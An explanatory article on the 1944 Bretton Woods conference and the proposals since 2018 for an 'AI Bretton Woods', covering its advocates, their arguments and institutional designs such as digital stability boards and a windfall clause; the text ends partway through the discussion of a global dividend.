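# Proposals for an "AI Bretton Woods" Conference

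## What the 1944 Bretton Woods conference did

The Bretton Woods conference, formally the United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference, was a meeting of 44 Allied countries at a hotel in New Hampshire from 1 to 22 July 1944, during the Second World War. The delegates agreed rules for exchange rates and payments between countries after the war. They also wrote the charters of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which both still exist. Politicians and economists have called for a "new Bretton Woods" many times since, and from 2020 onwards a few writers have called for one on digital technology and artificial intelligence. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the 1944 conference did, which was narrower than the name now suggests.

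### What had gone wrong between the wars

After the First World War, many governments tried to return to a system in which each currency was worth a fixed amount of gold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the Bretton Woods System* explains that this hurt countries that imported more than they exported. They lost gold, and to stop the loss they had to shrink their money supply, which pushed down prices and put people out of work. During the Depression, many governments stopped tying their currencies to gold instead.

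A country that devalues its currency can shift some of its unemployment to its trading partners, because its exports become cheaper abroad and its imports become more expensive at home. If its partners devalue too, the advantage disappears and merchants can no longer rely on any price. Economists call such devaluation a "beggar-thy-neighbour" policy, and the high tariffs and closed trading blocs of the 1930s worked the same way.

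International lending had hidden the problem for a while. *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization* (Riddle, 1943) describes how capital, much of it short-term, flowed from creditor to debtor countries, whose economies came to depend on a continuing supply of new loans. When that lending broke down, the debtors had to do all the adjusting.

President Franklin Roosevelt and his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, thought the economic conflicts of the 1930s had fed the nationalism behind World War II, and that open trade would help keep the peace. That is why their government was planning exchange rates during the war.

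### Two plans and a long preparation

The American plan came from Harry Dexter White, chief economist at the US Treasury. According to *75 Years Later, the Bretton Woods Conference Still Matters* (Hurowitz, 2019), White began work on it two weeks after Pearl Harbor, two and a half years before the conference. John Maynard Keynes, the most famous economist of the day, was drafting a rival plan for the British Treasury.

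Keynes's *Proposals for an International Clearing Union* (1942), in the version that went to Washington, applied the principle of an ordinary bank to whole countries. Central banks would hold accounts with a Clearing Union in a new international money called bancor. A country with a trade deficit would run an overdraft, up to a quota based on its pre-war trade, while a country with a surplus would build up a credit. Since nobody could take bancor out of the system, every overdraft would have a matching credit and the Union could never run out of funds.

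Keynes made the radical proposal that creditors share the burden of adjustment. A country would pay 1 per cent a year on any balance, debt or surplus, above a quarter of its quota, and a further 1 per cent on anything above half. Later accounts tend to overstate how strict this was. The 1942 draft describes the charges as useful but not essential, and it gives surplus countries the final say over their own policies. Debtors would face stricter terms, since the Union could require a country deeply in debt to devalue its currency, control capital outflows, or hand over gold.

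White proposed a fund of fixed size. Members would pay in gold and their own currencies, and a country in difficulty could draw on the fund. This limited how much the United States, which was expected to be the main creditor, could have to contribute. White's fund started at $5 billion, and no member had to put in more than its quota. Riddle calculated from pre-war trade figures that the overdraft rights under Keynes's plan came to about $30 billion, and that the United States might in theory have ended up financing nearly $26 billion of them. Keynes's trade-based formula would also have given the British Empire about 35 per cent of the votes and the United States 14 per cent.

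Keynes and White also disagreed about procedure. Keynes wanted Britain and the United States to write the charter themselves and invite others afterwards, to avoid "the delays and confused counsels of an international conference". White thought all the Allies should design the system, according to a review of his biography that the IMF published in 2022.

The American and British governments published their plans in April 1943, and Canadian experts produced a third that July. Officials met bilaterally and in larger groups for another year. In April 1944, experts from the Allied countries issued a joint statement that outlined the IMF, and a smaller group worked on the text in Atlantic City in June. After this preparation, 730 delegates arrived in New Hampshire. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau presided over the conference, and Keynes led the commission on the bank.

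Planning for the settlement began before the three-week conference, but the delegates still had real work to do. The World Bank's archivists list Mexico, Brazil, India, China and the Soviet Union among the active participants. Much of the argument over the bank concerned the balance between rebuilding Europe and developing poorer countries, with Latin American delegates pushing for development.

The result was much closer to White's plan. American power is the obvious explanation, since the United States held more than 60 per cent of the world's gold reserves and no fund could work without its money or the consent of its Congress. Boughton (2002), in *Why White, Not Keynes?*, accepts this explanation but thinks it incomplete. He argues that White also held different views from Keynes on key issues and was the more multilateral of the two. The final terms reflected White's success. The IMF's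 quotas came to $8.8 billion, of which the United States owed $2.75 billion, and the dollar took the role proposed for bancor.

### How the settlement worked

The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945) required each member to declare a "par value" for its currency, in gold or in dollars of a fixed gold weight, and to keep everyday exchange rates within 1 per cent of that value. The United States took a different role, promising to exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce when foreign monetary authorities asked. This tied other currencies to gold through the dollar.

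A member could change its par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a phrase the Articles never define. The Fund could not object to changes totalling 10 per cent or less of the original value. It could refuse larger changes, but if it accepted that the disequilibrium was real, it could not refuse because of the country's social or political policies. A government that devalued against the Fund's objection lost access to the Fund's money and might eventually have to leave.

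The Fund lent to countries so that they could hold their exchange rates without raising tariffs or putting their economies through a slump. A country with a quota of $100 million, for example, paid in up to $25 million in gold when it joined and the rest in its own currency. If it later ran short of dollars to pay for imports, it could buy them from the Fund with more of its own currency, normally up to $25 million worth a year, until the Fund held twice the quota in that currency. If the country had paid in $75 million of its currency at the start, it could buy $125 million worth of dollars over five years.

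This was formally a currency swap but worked as a loan. The country paid a fee, then charges that rose with the size and age of the debt, and had to buy back its own currency as its reserves recovered.

Two other provisions show how far the system was from free-market finance. The first let governments control capital movements permanently, and the Fund could ask for such controls if investors were pulling money out of a country that had borrowed from it. The second, the "scarce currency" clause, was what remained of Keynes's pressure on creditor countries, and Ghizoni's *Creation of the Bretton Woods System* describes it as a concession to him. If demand for a member's currency exceeded what the Fund could supply, the Fund would ration it and other members could restrict their dealings in it.

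The World Bank had the separate task of financing long-term investment. Its *Articles of Agreement of the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD)* (1944) set its capital at $10 billion. Governments paid 2 per cent in gold or dollars and owed another 18 per cent in their own currencies when the Bank called for it. The remaining 80 per cent was a guarantee, which the Bank could call on only to meet its own borrowings and the loans it had guaranteed. This guarantee let the Bank borrow from private investors and lend the money on. It lent mainly for specific projects, and only to borrowers who could not get reasonable terms elsewhere. If the borrower was not a member government, the member government where the project was located or its central bank had to guarantee repayment. Only IMF members could join the Bank.

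Each IMF member had 250 votes, plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, the amount it contributed to the Fund. Had all 44 countries joined, the United States would have had 27,750 votes out of 99,000, or 28 per cent. Britain, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and South Africa together would have had about 25 per cent, and Panama 255 votes. White's draft had capped any one country at a fifth of the total, but the final Articles left this limit out. Without it, the United States could alone block most amendments to the Articles and any change in quotas, because these needed four-fifths of the voting power.

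### What it left undone

Governments left trade to separate negotiations, although it was a large part of the reason for holding the conference. Those negotiations produced the Havana Charter and a plan for an International Trade Organization with a wide remit, including full employment and development. Opposition in the US Congress and the British parliament kept the organization from being established. Countries relied instead on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a more modest arrangement for lowering tariffs, which grew into the World Trade Organization half a century later.

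The new institutions did not rebuild Europe. Hamilton's 2024 history for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, recounts how Europe could no longer pay for imports in 1947 and the IMF held back for fear of exhausting its resources. The United States stepped in with its own aid programme, the Marshall Plan. The Soviet Union, which had taken part in the talks and had the third-largest quota, never joined, though Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia signed.

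The exchange-rate system took a long time to start. The IMF's Articles of Agreement let members keep wartime restrictions on payments during a transition, and Western European currencies became freely convertible for trade only in 1958. By then, other countries were earning dollars faster than the United States was acquiring gold, and foreigners eventually held more dollars than American gold could cover. President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August 1971, and by 1973 the major currencies were floating.

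Economists still argue about why the Bretton Woods system collapsed. *The Imbalances of the Bretton Woods System 1965 to 1973* (Bordo, 2018) attributes the collapse mainly to American inflation after 1965, caused by loose fiscal and monetary policy. *The operation and demise of the Bretton Woods system* (Bordo, 2017) also points to flaws in the system's structure and to important members that would not follow its rules. These explanations are compatible because the system depended on American restraint, and the United States was the member the IMF was least able to compel.

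The IMF and the World Bank outlasted the system they had served. Chatham House's *Renew the Bretton Woods System* (2019) describes how the IMF turned to monitoring its members' economic policies and attached broader conditions to its loans, while the World Bank moved from European reconstruction to development in poorer countries. Voting shares changed more slowly. In 2019 the United States still had over 16 per cent of IMF votes, enough to block the most fundamental changes, while China had 6 per cent.

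### The conference, the rules and the institutions

Historians disagree about when "Bretton Woods" existed. Hamilton cites one who pronounced it dead by 1949, another who thinks it began only in the late 1950s, and others who think it survives in the dominance of the dollar. Some people are nostalgic for it as an order that left governments room to pursue full employment at home. Critics, many of them in former colonies, hold it responsible for global inequality. They have a point about representation, since the governments that signed the IMF's Articles also did so on behalf of their colonies.

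"Bretton Woods" can mean the conference, the monetary rules or the institutions, and much of the confusion about it comes from mixing them up. The conference lasted three weeks and followed years of drafting, during a war and under American predominance, conditions that may be missing today. The monetary rules, which set fixed but adjustable exchange rates and linked the dollar to gold, worked more or less as intended from 1958 to 1971. The institutions are now about eighty years old.

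Calls for a new Bretton Woods can refer to the conference, its rules or its institutions. Chatham House wanted a conference to rewrite the IMF's purposes and redistribute its votes. The scholars Michael Pettis and Robert Hockett, whom Hamilton discusses, want rules, in particular Keynes's rejected mechanism for making surplus countries adjust. The Bridgetown Initiative, a campaign to reform climate finance, would keep the existing institutions and give them more to do. A call for an AI Bretton Woods could mean any of the three, and the record of 1944 supports some better than others. For instance, the IMF's long life is poor evidence for its original rules, which broke down within thirty years.

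## Who has called for an AI Bretton Woods, and why

Few people have called for a Bretton Woods for AI, and most of them did so in one short article each. Some want what the delegates of 1944 wanted, a world economy less exposed to shocks and to countries solving their problems at each other's expense. Others want common technical standards or a leading role for their own country, and use the name because readers recognise it. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history of the term, the name appeals because it recalls a long period of prosperity and relative calm in the West, and because a precedent makes any reform look more solid.

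### The digital forerunners

The earliest call came from Jim Balsillie, a Canadian businessman who then chaired the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. On 20 November 2018 he gave the keynote at an IMF forum on statistics in Washington. The IMF billed the talk as *Measuring Intangible Assets (IP & Data)*, but its text, *Why We Need a Second Bretton Woods Gathering* (Balsillie, 2018), went well beyond measurement.

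He began with the growth of intangible assets such as patents and data, which by his figures rose from 16 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 in 1976 to almost 90 per cent by 2018. Opening markets to manufactured goods brings in competitors. But a company that relies on software and data can serve each additional customer at almost no cost, so an open market for its products tends to end with one winner.

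Balsillie expected machine learning to have a similar effect on work. He thought some skilled workers would earn more, but total pay for skilled work would almost certainly fall, with the money going to the owners of the dominant AI systems. A universal basic income might become the main safety net. Taxes on wealth and on economic rents (profits above what competition would allow) could pay for public goods such as education.

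He asked the IMF to bring about "a new Bretton Woods moment", meaning an actual gathering of its member countries to write new rules. He proposed no new institution. The IMF's *One-on-One Discussion* (2018) records his conversation about the idea straight afterwards with Christine Lagarde, then head of the IMF.

CIGI's president, Rohinton Medhora, and Taylor Owen of McGill University made the next call early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Their article, *A Post-COVID-19 Digital Bretton Woods*, appeared in Project Syndicate, and McGill dates it to 17 April 2020. They saw the crisis as an opportunity because governments were passing laws that had been unthinkable months before, and the IMF and World Bank were under pressure to abandon their usual rules to save developing economies. They argued that world leaders should therefore "pick up where they left off" in 1944 and deal with digital technology.

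Medhora restated the call the following year with Robert Fay, a CIGI colleague, in a brief for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20. The brief, *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (Fay and Medhora 2021), proposed a Digital Stability Board to watch for risks from data, AI and online platforms and coordinate standards. Fay had already argued for such a board in 2019. The proposed board was modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up during the financial crisis without a treaty. So although Fay and Medhora invoke the 44-country Bretton Woods conference, they ask for a decision by the leaders of the G20.

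Balsillie chaired CIGI, Medhora ran it and Fay headed its work on the digital economy, so the early literature largely reflects one think tank's view rather than several independent ones.

Pentland, Lipton and Hardjono (2021), a group at MIT, came to the idea from finance. In *Time for a New, Digital Bretton Woods*, published in *Barron's* on 18 June 2021, they warned that national digital currencies could split world trade into blocs, some of which would avoid the dollar. They also expected countries to use new digital trading platforms to undercut each other by lowering corporate taxes, loosening privacy laws and weakening intellectual property protection. This would be a less visible form of the beggar-thy-neighbour policies of the 1930s, so their call is closer than any other to the concerns behind the 1944 conference.

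It mentions AI only in passing, however. Its three authors wanted to renovate the existing multilateral institutions with secure digital platforms. They had helped design such platforms, so they were not neutral about the proposal.

Pentland has since written about a looser arrangement, one that countries can make without a worldwide conference. In *Big Changes in the World* (2026), an essay on that year's Davos meeting, he describes the post-war order as something the United States "imposed" when it was the clear superpower. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, published a version of the essay as *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* (2026). Its summary describes mid-sized countries making new agreements on shared digital infrastructure as trust in the old order erodes.

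### The calls about AI

From mid-2025, writers began to apply the name "Bretton Woods" to AI itself. In *The 2026 Impact Summit could become the Bretton Woods of AI*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper *Mint* on 31 July, Jaspreet Bindra (2025) suggested that the AI summit already scheduled for New Delhi could fill that role. Bindra argued that the summit would be a historic moment if India used it to establish how AI should serve people.

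An essay on an online forum that year also used the analogy, arguing that the United States wanted to dominate AI but was missing its chance by neglecting multilateral institutions, which had helped it build influence in the past. When readers asked why American dominance would be good, the author replied that this was a separate question and that the puzzle was why Washington was making this choice.

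*Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (Gundani, 2025) is a commentary about trust, written for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center and dated 5 November 2025. It reported on the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank, where Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, said that no state could contain AI's risks alone. He proposed a scientific body for AI safety like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Tambudzai Gundani suggested that stability might now require a "Bretton Woods for algorithms", built on transparency, accountability and evidence. In practice, this meant compatible standards and trusted exchange of data. She did not herself call for a conference or a new body.

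Jake Yu, who heads the Continuum Institute, a research group on AI governance, called for a World Council for Cooperative Intelligence in *Building trust in AI through a new global governance framework*, written for the World Economic Forum. Governments, research laboratories and standards bodies would jointly found the council, and a task force would draft its charter. The council would be small and would reconcile and validate standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization rather than write its own. It would concentrate on systemic risks and on whether AI systems approved in one country can work in another.

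In his prose, Yu compares this to the institutions that nations built in the 20th century to stabilise currencies, but he does not use the name Bretton Woods. He argues that conflicting national rules undermine trust and so hold back growth. As evidence, he cites early research on Italy's 2023 ban of a major AI service, which may have caused the most exposed firms to underperform by about 9 per cent. That finding is a reason to be wary of bans, but it is little evidence on whether common rules would work better than different ones.

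The most demanding proposal came from Pakistan. Zulfiqar Ali Shirazi (2026) noted in *The World Needs a Digital Bretton Woods*, a column in the *Daily Times* on 15 January, that a handful of countries and companies control advanced chips, models and cloud computing. He warned that countries without them may come to run their hospitals, banks and schools on foreign systems, whose owners could attach political conditions. His remedies include a global fund to give developing economies access to computing power, shared research facilities, and a charter guaranteeing states control over their data. He also wanted poorer countries to have the real say they lacked in 1944.

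Others in 2026 have connected AI to Bretton Woods in the literal, monetary sense, without calling for a conference. In *The Monetary Order of the AI Age* (2026), a working paper for the think tank Robert Triffin International, Ajita Agarwala argues that countries which buy AI services priced in dollars become more dependent on the dollar, as oil importers did before them. Agarwala proposes that coalitions of countries pool their monetary sovereignty through compatible central bank digital currencies and shared AI capacity. In November a former Chinese vice finance minister said that AI and the conversion of assets into digital tokens were undermining the logic of the Bretton Woods system, according to Yicai Global's *AI, Tokenization Transform Bretton Woods System's Foundations, China's Ex-Vice Finance Minister Says* (2026).

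| Author | Venue | Date | Is a conference asked for? | Institution named | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balsillie | IMF forum, Washington | November 2018 | Yes, of IMF members | None; the IMF would convene | Sharing gains, work, privacy, security |
| Medhora and Owen | Project Syndicate | April 2020 | A new settlement on the model of 1944 | Digital Stability Board, in Medhora's 2021 brief | Governing digital technology |
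| Pentland and colleagues | *Barron's* | June 2021 | Not spelled out | None; renovate existing bodies | Financial stability, trade, tax |
| Fay and Medhora | T20 brief | September 2021 | No, a G20 decision | Digital Stability Board | Standards and oversight of risks |
| Bindra | *Mint* | July 2025 | An existing summit in New Delhi | The summit itself | Direction of AI, Indian leadership |
| Gundani | George Washington University | November 2025 | No | None | Standards and trust |
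| Yu | World Economic Forum | November 2025 | No, a task force | World Council for Cooperative Intelligence | Standards and trust |
| Shirazi | *Daily Times* | January 2026 | Not spelled out | Compute access fund, among others | Access for poorer countries |

Three of these calls are economic. Balsillie's is about who receives the income from AI, Pentland and colleagues' is about money and tax, and Shirazi's is about development. Gundani and Yu expect economic benefits from their proposals, but they ask for technical standards and trust. Bindra and the American essayist are interested in which country leads. Fay and Medhora's call is partly economic, since they list monopoly and the unequal distribution of gains among the problems but give their board mostly regulatory work.

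Only Balsillie clearly called for an actual conference that would address AI's effect on incomes, and he did so four years before ChatGPT was released. The later calls focus more on AI and, except for Shirazi's, less on economics.

### The argument for a conference

No single author makes the whole case for a conference. Between them, though, they supply an argument with four premises:

1. AI's economic effects cross borders, so countries cannot manage them alone.
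2. No existing international body has a mandate that covers them.
3. Rules are easier to agree before governments and companies have too much to lose.
4. A single conference lets governments give way on one issue in return for gains on another.

Shirazi and Gundani both rely on the claim about borders, but James Görgen, an adviser in Brazil's trade ministry and a critic of the current debate, gives the clearest economic version of it. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026), he notes that AI's revenues go to a handful of companies from two countries, while job losses will be worldwide. He expects the worst losses in economies that export the services AI agents are learning to perform. Such a country would lose wages and tax revenue and have little claim on the profits of the foreign company that replaced its workers.

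Still, not every worldwide problem needs worldwide rules. A government can do much of what Balsillie recommends by itself, such as making pensions portable and supporting retraining. A conference is needed for measures that fail when only one country adopts them, and tax is the best candidate. If a government taxes the rents from AI, as Balsillie recommends, and other governments behave as Pentland and colleagues fear, one of them will cut its own rate and AI companies will book their profits there. The case for worldwide rules is therefore strong for taxing AI companies but much weaker for helping workers change jobs.

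Those calling for a conference disagree about whether existing institutions are suited to the task. Fay and Medhora argue that the IMF and World Bank "have their hands full" and could not cover the whole range of digital issues even if they worked together. They think reform led by existing bodies would stay piecemeal. Yu agrees that countries have no shared venue for coordinating their rules. Balsillie, from the same think tank as Fay and Medhora, thought the IMF's responsibility for stability, employment and poverty made it the right body to start the process.

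Both views can be right, because a body may be able to call a meeting without being able to manage what results from it. The gap has also narrowed a little. Gundani describes an IMF index of countries' readiness for AI and a new United Nations scientific panel, but these can only inform governments, not set rules for them. No institution appears to have a mandate for AI's economic effects as a whole. Whether one is needed depends on how closely the separate issues are connected.

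Shirazi wants governments to act early and "build rules before disorder fills the vacuum", whereas the founders of Bretton Woods acted after a catastrophe. Arguments like this draw on two ideas. One is that institutions take years to build, so governments that start late will be unprepared. The other is that governments will accept fairer rules while they do not yet know who will win.

Only the bargaining idea supports holding a conference, and the accounts given by people calling for one count against it. In 2018 Balsillie was already describing the United States, China and the European Union as building rival systems, each designed to favour its own economy, and Fay and Medhora gave much the same description three years later. So interests in data and platforms were already entrenched before most of these articles appeared. The idea is more plausible for gains that have not arrived yet,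 because a government can more easily promise to share a windfall before its voters count on the money.

Balsillie was also the first to make the case for dealing with everything at once. He argued that cyber security, fair access to the new economy and each society's right to make its own choices "can only be resolved satisfactorily if done together", because the issues are connected. In his view, a rule on who may hold data affects privacy, profits and national security at once. Pentland and colleagues wanted one process for trade, tax, finance and technical standards, and acknowledged that this would be wider than the 1944 effort, which left trade for later.

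Shamel Azmeh, who teaches international development at the University of Manchester, comes closer to describing a bargain. Azmeh's undated article from the pandemic years, *Navigating a New Digital Era Means Changing the World Economic Order*, presents the 1944 settlement as a compromise between Americans who wanted full economic liberalisation and other countries that resisted it.

Azmeh sees a similar split over digital trade. The United States has pushed for data to flow freely across borders, while India, Indonesia and South Africa have resisted because they fear the effect on their own economies, and talks at the World Trade Organization have stalled. A wider agenda might make a deal possible. India, for instance, could accept freer data flows in exchange for cheap access to computing power or a larger share of the tax that foreign platforms pay. None of those calling for a conference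 has worked out such a deal, though it is the best reason for holding one conference instead of several. Azmeh supports the idea only conditionally. He wants a broader debate before governments meet, because strict global rules could stop poorer countries from developing their own digital industries.

Together, the premises support a negotiation over tax, data and access to computing, where countries want different things and have something to exchange. They give less support to the proposals about standards, because specialist bodies can agree on technical standards one at a time. Yu's council would itself build on standards those bodies have already written.

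### "We Must Act Now"

The most prominent recent appeal for new economic institutions came from a separate group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, who released a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy on 13 July 2026. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signatories. Two days later McKendrick (2026), in *A Call For AI Clarity, From Leading Thinkers And Doers*, counted close to 1,800 endorsements.

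The signatories think AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They want governments and industry to start building policies and institutions that would make AI complement workers instead of replacing them. Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia on leave at the AI company Anthropic, explained the urgency by saying that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This argument about preparation time applies to a national unemployment scheme as much as to a world conference.

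The statement names no institution, national or international. Görgen complains that it calls for guardrails and institutions without saying who will pay for the guardrails or control the institutions. He also objects to the phrase "our economy" because it implies that the whole world would share the gains and losses evenly. The criticism is fair, but fewer Nobel laureates would probably have signed the four-sentence statement if it had committed them to a particular institution.

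The economists focus on jobs and the distribution of income but have not said what should be built. Most of those calling for an AI Bretton Woods have something in mind to build, but it would do little about jobs or income. Some proposals would pay people around the world directly from AI's profits, such as the global dividend system in Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution*, written for the Windfall Trust, but neither Balsillie nor Shirazi asks for such a system.

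Others have been quicker to make specific proposals. Görgen notes that in June and July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for governing AI. Anthropic's plan was modelled on the American aviation regulator, Google DeepMind's on the American regulator of stockbrokers, and OpenAI's on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Then, in the same week as the economists' statement, China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

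## How the proposed institutions would work

A few writers have proposed institutions that a conference on AI and the economy could consider, and three of the designs are detailed enough to examine. Two are boards that would watch for dangers that cross borders, as the Financial Stability Board (FSB) does in finance. The third is a fund that would pay people around the world a share of AI's profits.

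None of these proposals calls for a founding conference. Fay and Medhora come closest, but they would leave the creation of their board to the G20. The other board and the fund are only ideas that a conference could consider.

### The financial risks

The worry about financial stability starts with how companies pay for data centres. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, published on 15 October 2026, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva wrote that the share of investment-grade bonds issued by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, had risen from less than 1 per cent to 10 per cent in two years. Cautious investors buy these bonds because rating agencies think the borrowers are unlikely to default. Trouble at a few technology companies could therefore cause losses for people who did not intend to invest in AI.

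Georgieva also warned about circular deals, in which a hyperscaler invests in an AI laboratory that buys computing from it. If the laboratory fails to find enough paying customers, the hyperscaler loses both a buyer and the value of its investment, and it may still owe money on the data centre.

She thinks disappointing earnings or a serious cyberattack could set off a fall in share prices. In a severe case, the fall would cascade through companies that have borrowed heavily and depend on each other. Because foreigners own many of these assets, "the losses could spread around the world", which gives even countries with no AI industry a reason to care how American companies finance their AI industry.

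But Georgieva thinks regulators can contain the risks with tools they already have, such as rules on how much capital banks hold and how much they lend to one borrower. She does not ask for a new institution. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, warned G20 finance ministers in August that heavy borrowing by investors, high share prices and optimism about AI could make a market fall worse (FSB, 2026). He also called on authorities to support the safe release of AI models, an issue that extends beyond finance.

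### What the IMF already does

Besides lending, the IMF studies AI's effects on its members, advises them and trains their officials. It estimates that AI could affect about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and 60 per cent in advanced economies. Georgieva sees no effect on overall employment yet. But in Asia and the Pacific, demand for workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 10 per cent.

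In December 2025 the IMF and the University of Virginia held a workshop on what would happen if AI improved much faster than most economists expect. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts worked through two scenarios. They first assumed that governments changed nothing, then considered how governments might respond. The Windfall Trust, the organisation behind the global dividend, helped to write the scenarios.

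In both scenarios, AI matches human experts within five years and can do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s. They differ in how quickly people put it to use:

- **Baseline diffusion.** Licensing rules, job protection, public hostility and a lack of infrastructure slow AI's spread. Older workers tend to keep their jobs while younger ones struggle to find work. In 2027 investors decide that the returns are too low, and companies that borrowed to build data centres face a reckoning.
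- **Runaway diffusion.** AI spreads quickly with few restrictions. Some companies operate with almost no employees, and robots build more robots. Many people lose their jobs and cannot repay their loans, which puts pressure on banks.

The crash that Georgieva fears is closest to the baseline scenario, in which AI disappoints investors. In the runaway scenario, AI works well, and banks' trouble starts when households lose their wages. Anyone monitoring only share prices and company debt could miss this.

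Barhoumi and colleagues also explain why governments cannot tell who will need help by counting the jobs exposed to AI. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of taxi driving, so more people could do the job and wages stagnated or fell. Proofreading software does the simpler part of an editor's work, which tends to raise pay for the editors who remain but leaves fewer of them.

They want governments to collect better data on AI investment and use, and they want the IMF to treat AI as a shock that may affect countries very unequally. These are the authors' views, not IMF policy. The IMF could do most of this without a new charter, but it deals with governments and has no power to inspect an AI company.

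### The Digital Stability Board

In *Digital Platforms Require a Global Governance Framework* (2019), Fay, a former Bank of Canada official, proposed a board that would deal with technology companies. Officials from member countries would meet in a plenary to set the board's goals. Regulators, standards bodies, civil society groups and the companies would do the detailed work in smaller groups and report back. Members would pay for the board, with help from donations.

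Fay first wanted to launch the board through the International Grand Committee, a group of legislators from 11 countries concerned about social media, and announce it for the 75th anniversary of Bretton Woods. He still treated the committee as the board's political base in *The role of international policymaking and cooperation* (Fay, 2020), a talk to the UN's trade and development body. He also wanted developing countries to join the discussions. By his count, nearly 6 billion people live outside the United States, the European Union and China and have little say over the rules made there.

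By 2021 he and Medhora had turned to the G20, a sensible change because its leaders can commit their governments, which legislators cannot do. But most developing countries have no seat of their own in the G20. Its finance ministers have also kept to general statements. When they met in North Carolina at the end of August 2026, they backed investment in AI and called for responsible innovation and financial stability, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026).

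To judge risks, the board would need to see the companies' data and algorithms. Fay and Medhora expect the companies to resist, but argue that regulators already have this kind of access to banks and drug makers. They are right in principle, but banks give regulators access because national laws require it. Without a treaty, the board would depend on its members to pass similar laws and share what they learned.

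The board would start with technical standards, which governments could adapt to their own values. It would then review how well countries and companies followed the standards. Fay and Medhora suggest an annual report on digital risks, and they want the IMF and World Bank to use the board's reviews in their assessments of each country.

A government or company that ignored the proposed board would risk only a critical report and some embarrassment. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) works in much the same way, and Fay and Medhora credit it with reforming global finance against strong opposition. They dismiss its predecessor as a "talk shop" because no country had to act on its recommendations, but the FSB's recommendations are not binding either. The financial crisis probably did more than the new structure to make governments cooperate, and AI has not yet caused a comparable crisis.

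### The Geotechnology Stability Board

Ian Bremmer, who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, proposed a stronger body in *The AI power paradox* (2023). Their Geotechnology Stability Board would aim to keep AI from causing conflict and crises between countries. They also proposed a scientific panel and an arrangement between the United States and China to limit the spread of dangerous AI.

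Technical experts would run the proposed body, with support from national regulators and standards bodies. Bremmer and Suleyman do not say which countries would sit on it, though they want every major AI power to take part. They would also let AI companies attend summits and sign agreements, because governments "neither understand nor control AI". Suleyman ran an AI company, so he was not neutral. He and Bremmer do, however, warn that companies might use their influence to weaken the rules.

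Regulators would have direct access to important AI models and would oversee the whole supply chain, from chips to finished products. The board would pool the regulators' expertise and prepare for and respond to crises. It would also try to stop companies from moving to the country with the weakest rules.

Unlike the FSB, the board could take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had uploaded, or direct national authorities to do so. This might work only for a short time. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves say that governments can do little to stop models from spreading once they have been trained, and a takedown order would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

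The proposal calls for making withdrawal "costly enough to deter noncompliance" but does not specify what states would lose by leaving. It would also give states a final veto over policy decisions, which is hard to reconcile with deterring noncompliance. If a government can veto the removal of a model from servers on its territory, the system has the kind of gap that, according to the proposal, AI governance cannot tolerate. If governments lack that veto, they would be giving the board more authority than they gave the IMF in 1944.

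The IMF could punish a member by refusing to lend to it. Neither board would have money to lend, so neither could use loans to punish members or to help a country that investors had fled.

Despite their names, the boards would also do little about the risks Georgieva describes. Fay's board would cover issues like privacy, competition, disinformation and elections, while Bremmer and Suleyman's would handle dangerous models and geopolitical crises. Financial regulators would still be responsible for supervising the debts of AI companies and their lenders. If the main purpose of a conference were to address the risk of a crash, it would do better to get the FSB and IMF more information about those debts than to copy either institution.

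### From the windfall clause to a global dividend

People who want to share AI's gains have a different problem, which is getting the money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests asking companies to sign contracts in advance, promising to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous compared with the world economy.

As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profits within its band, so a company would always keep more by earning more. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It would owe 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world product, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that.

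O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect the world to produce $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next band and $464 billion on the rest, or $488 billion in total.

A company might sign because the promise costs little while windfall profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that signing would cost a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning them about $650 million in present value, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The argument is much weaker for a company that already expects a windfall, because signing would mean giving up money its shareholders are counting on.

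The clause needs no conference, since each company can sign it on its own. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. They prefer the clause for now because it needs individual companies to agree, rather than political majorities, and because it could pay people in other countries, which most taxes do not. They leave open who would distribute the money.

Anna Yelizarova's global dividend is meant to fill that gap. She thinks the original clause is too weak because companies can shift or hide profits and delay reaching the threshold. She proposes several other sources of money. A fund could own shares in AI companies and their suppliers, or governments could tax AI profits and pass on part of the proceeds. Companies that replaced many workers could also be required to pay to use the most advanced AI.

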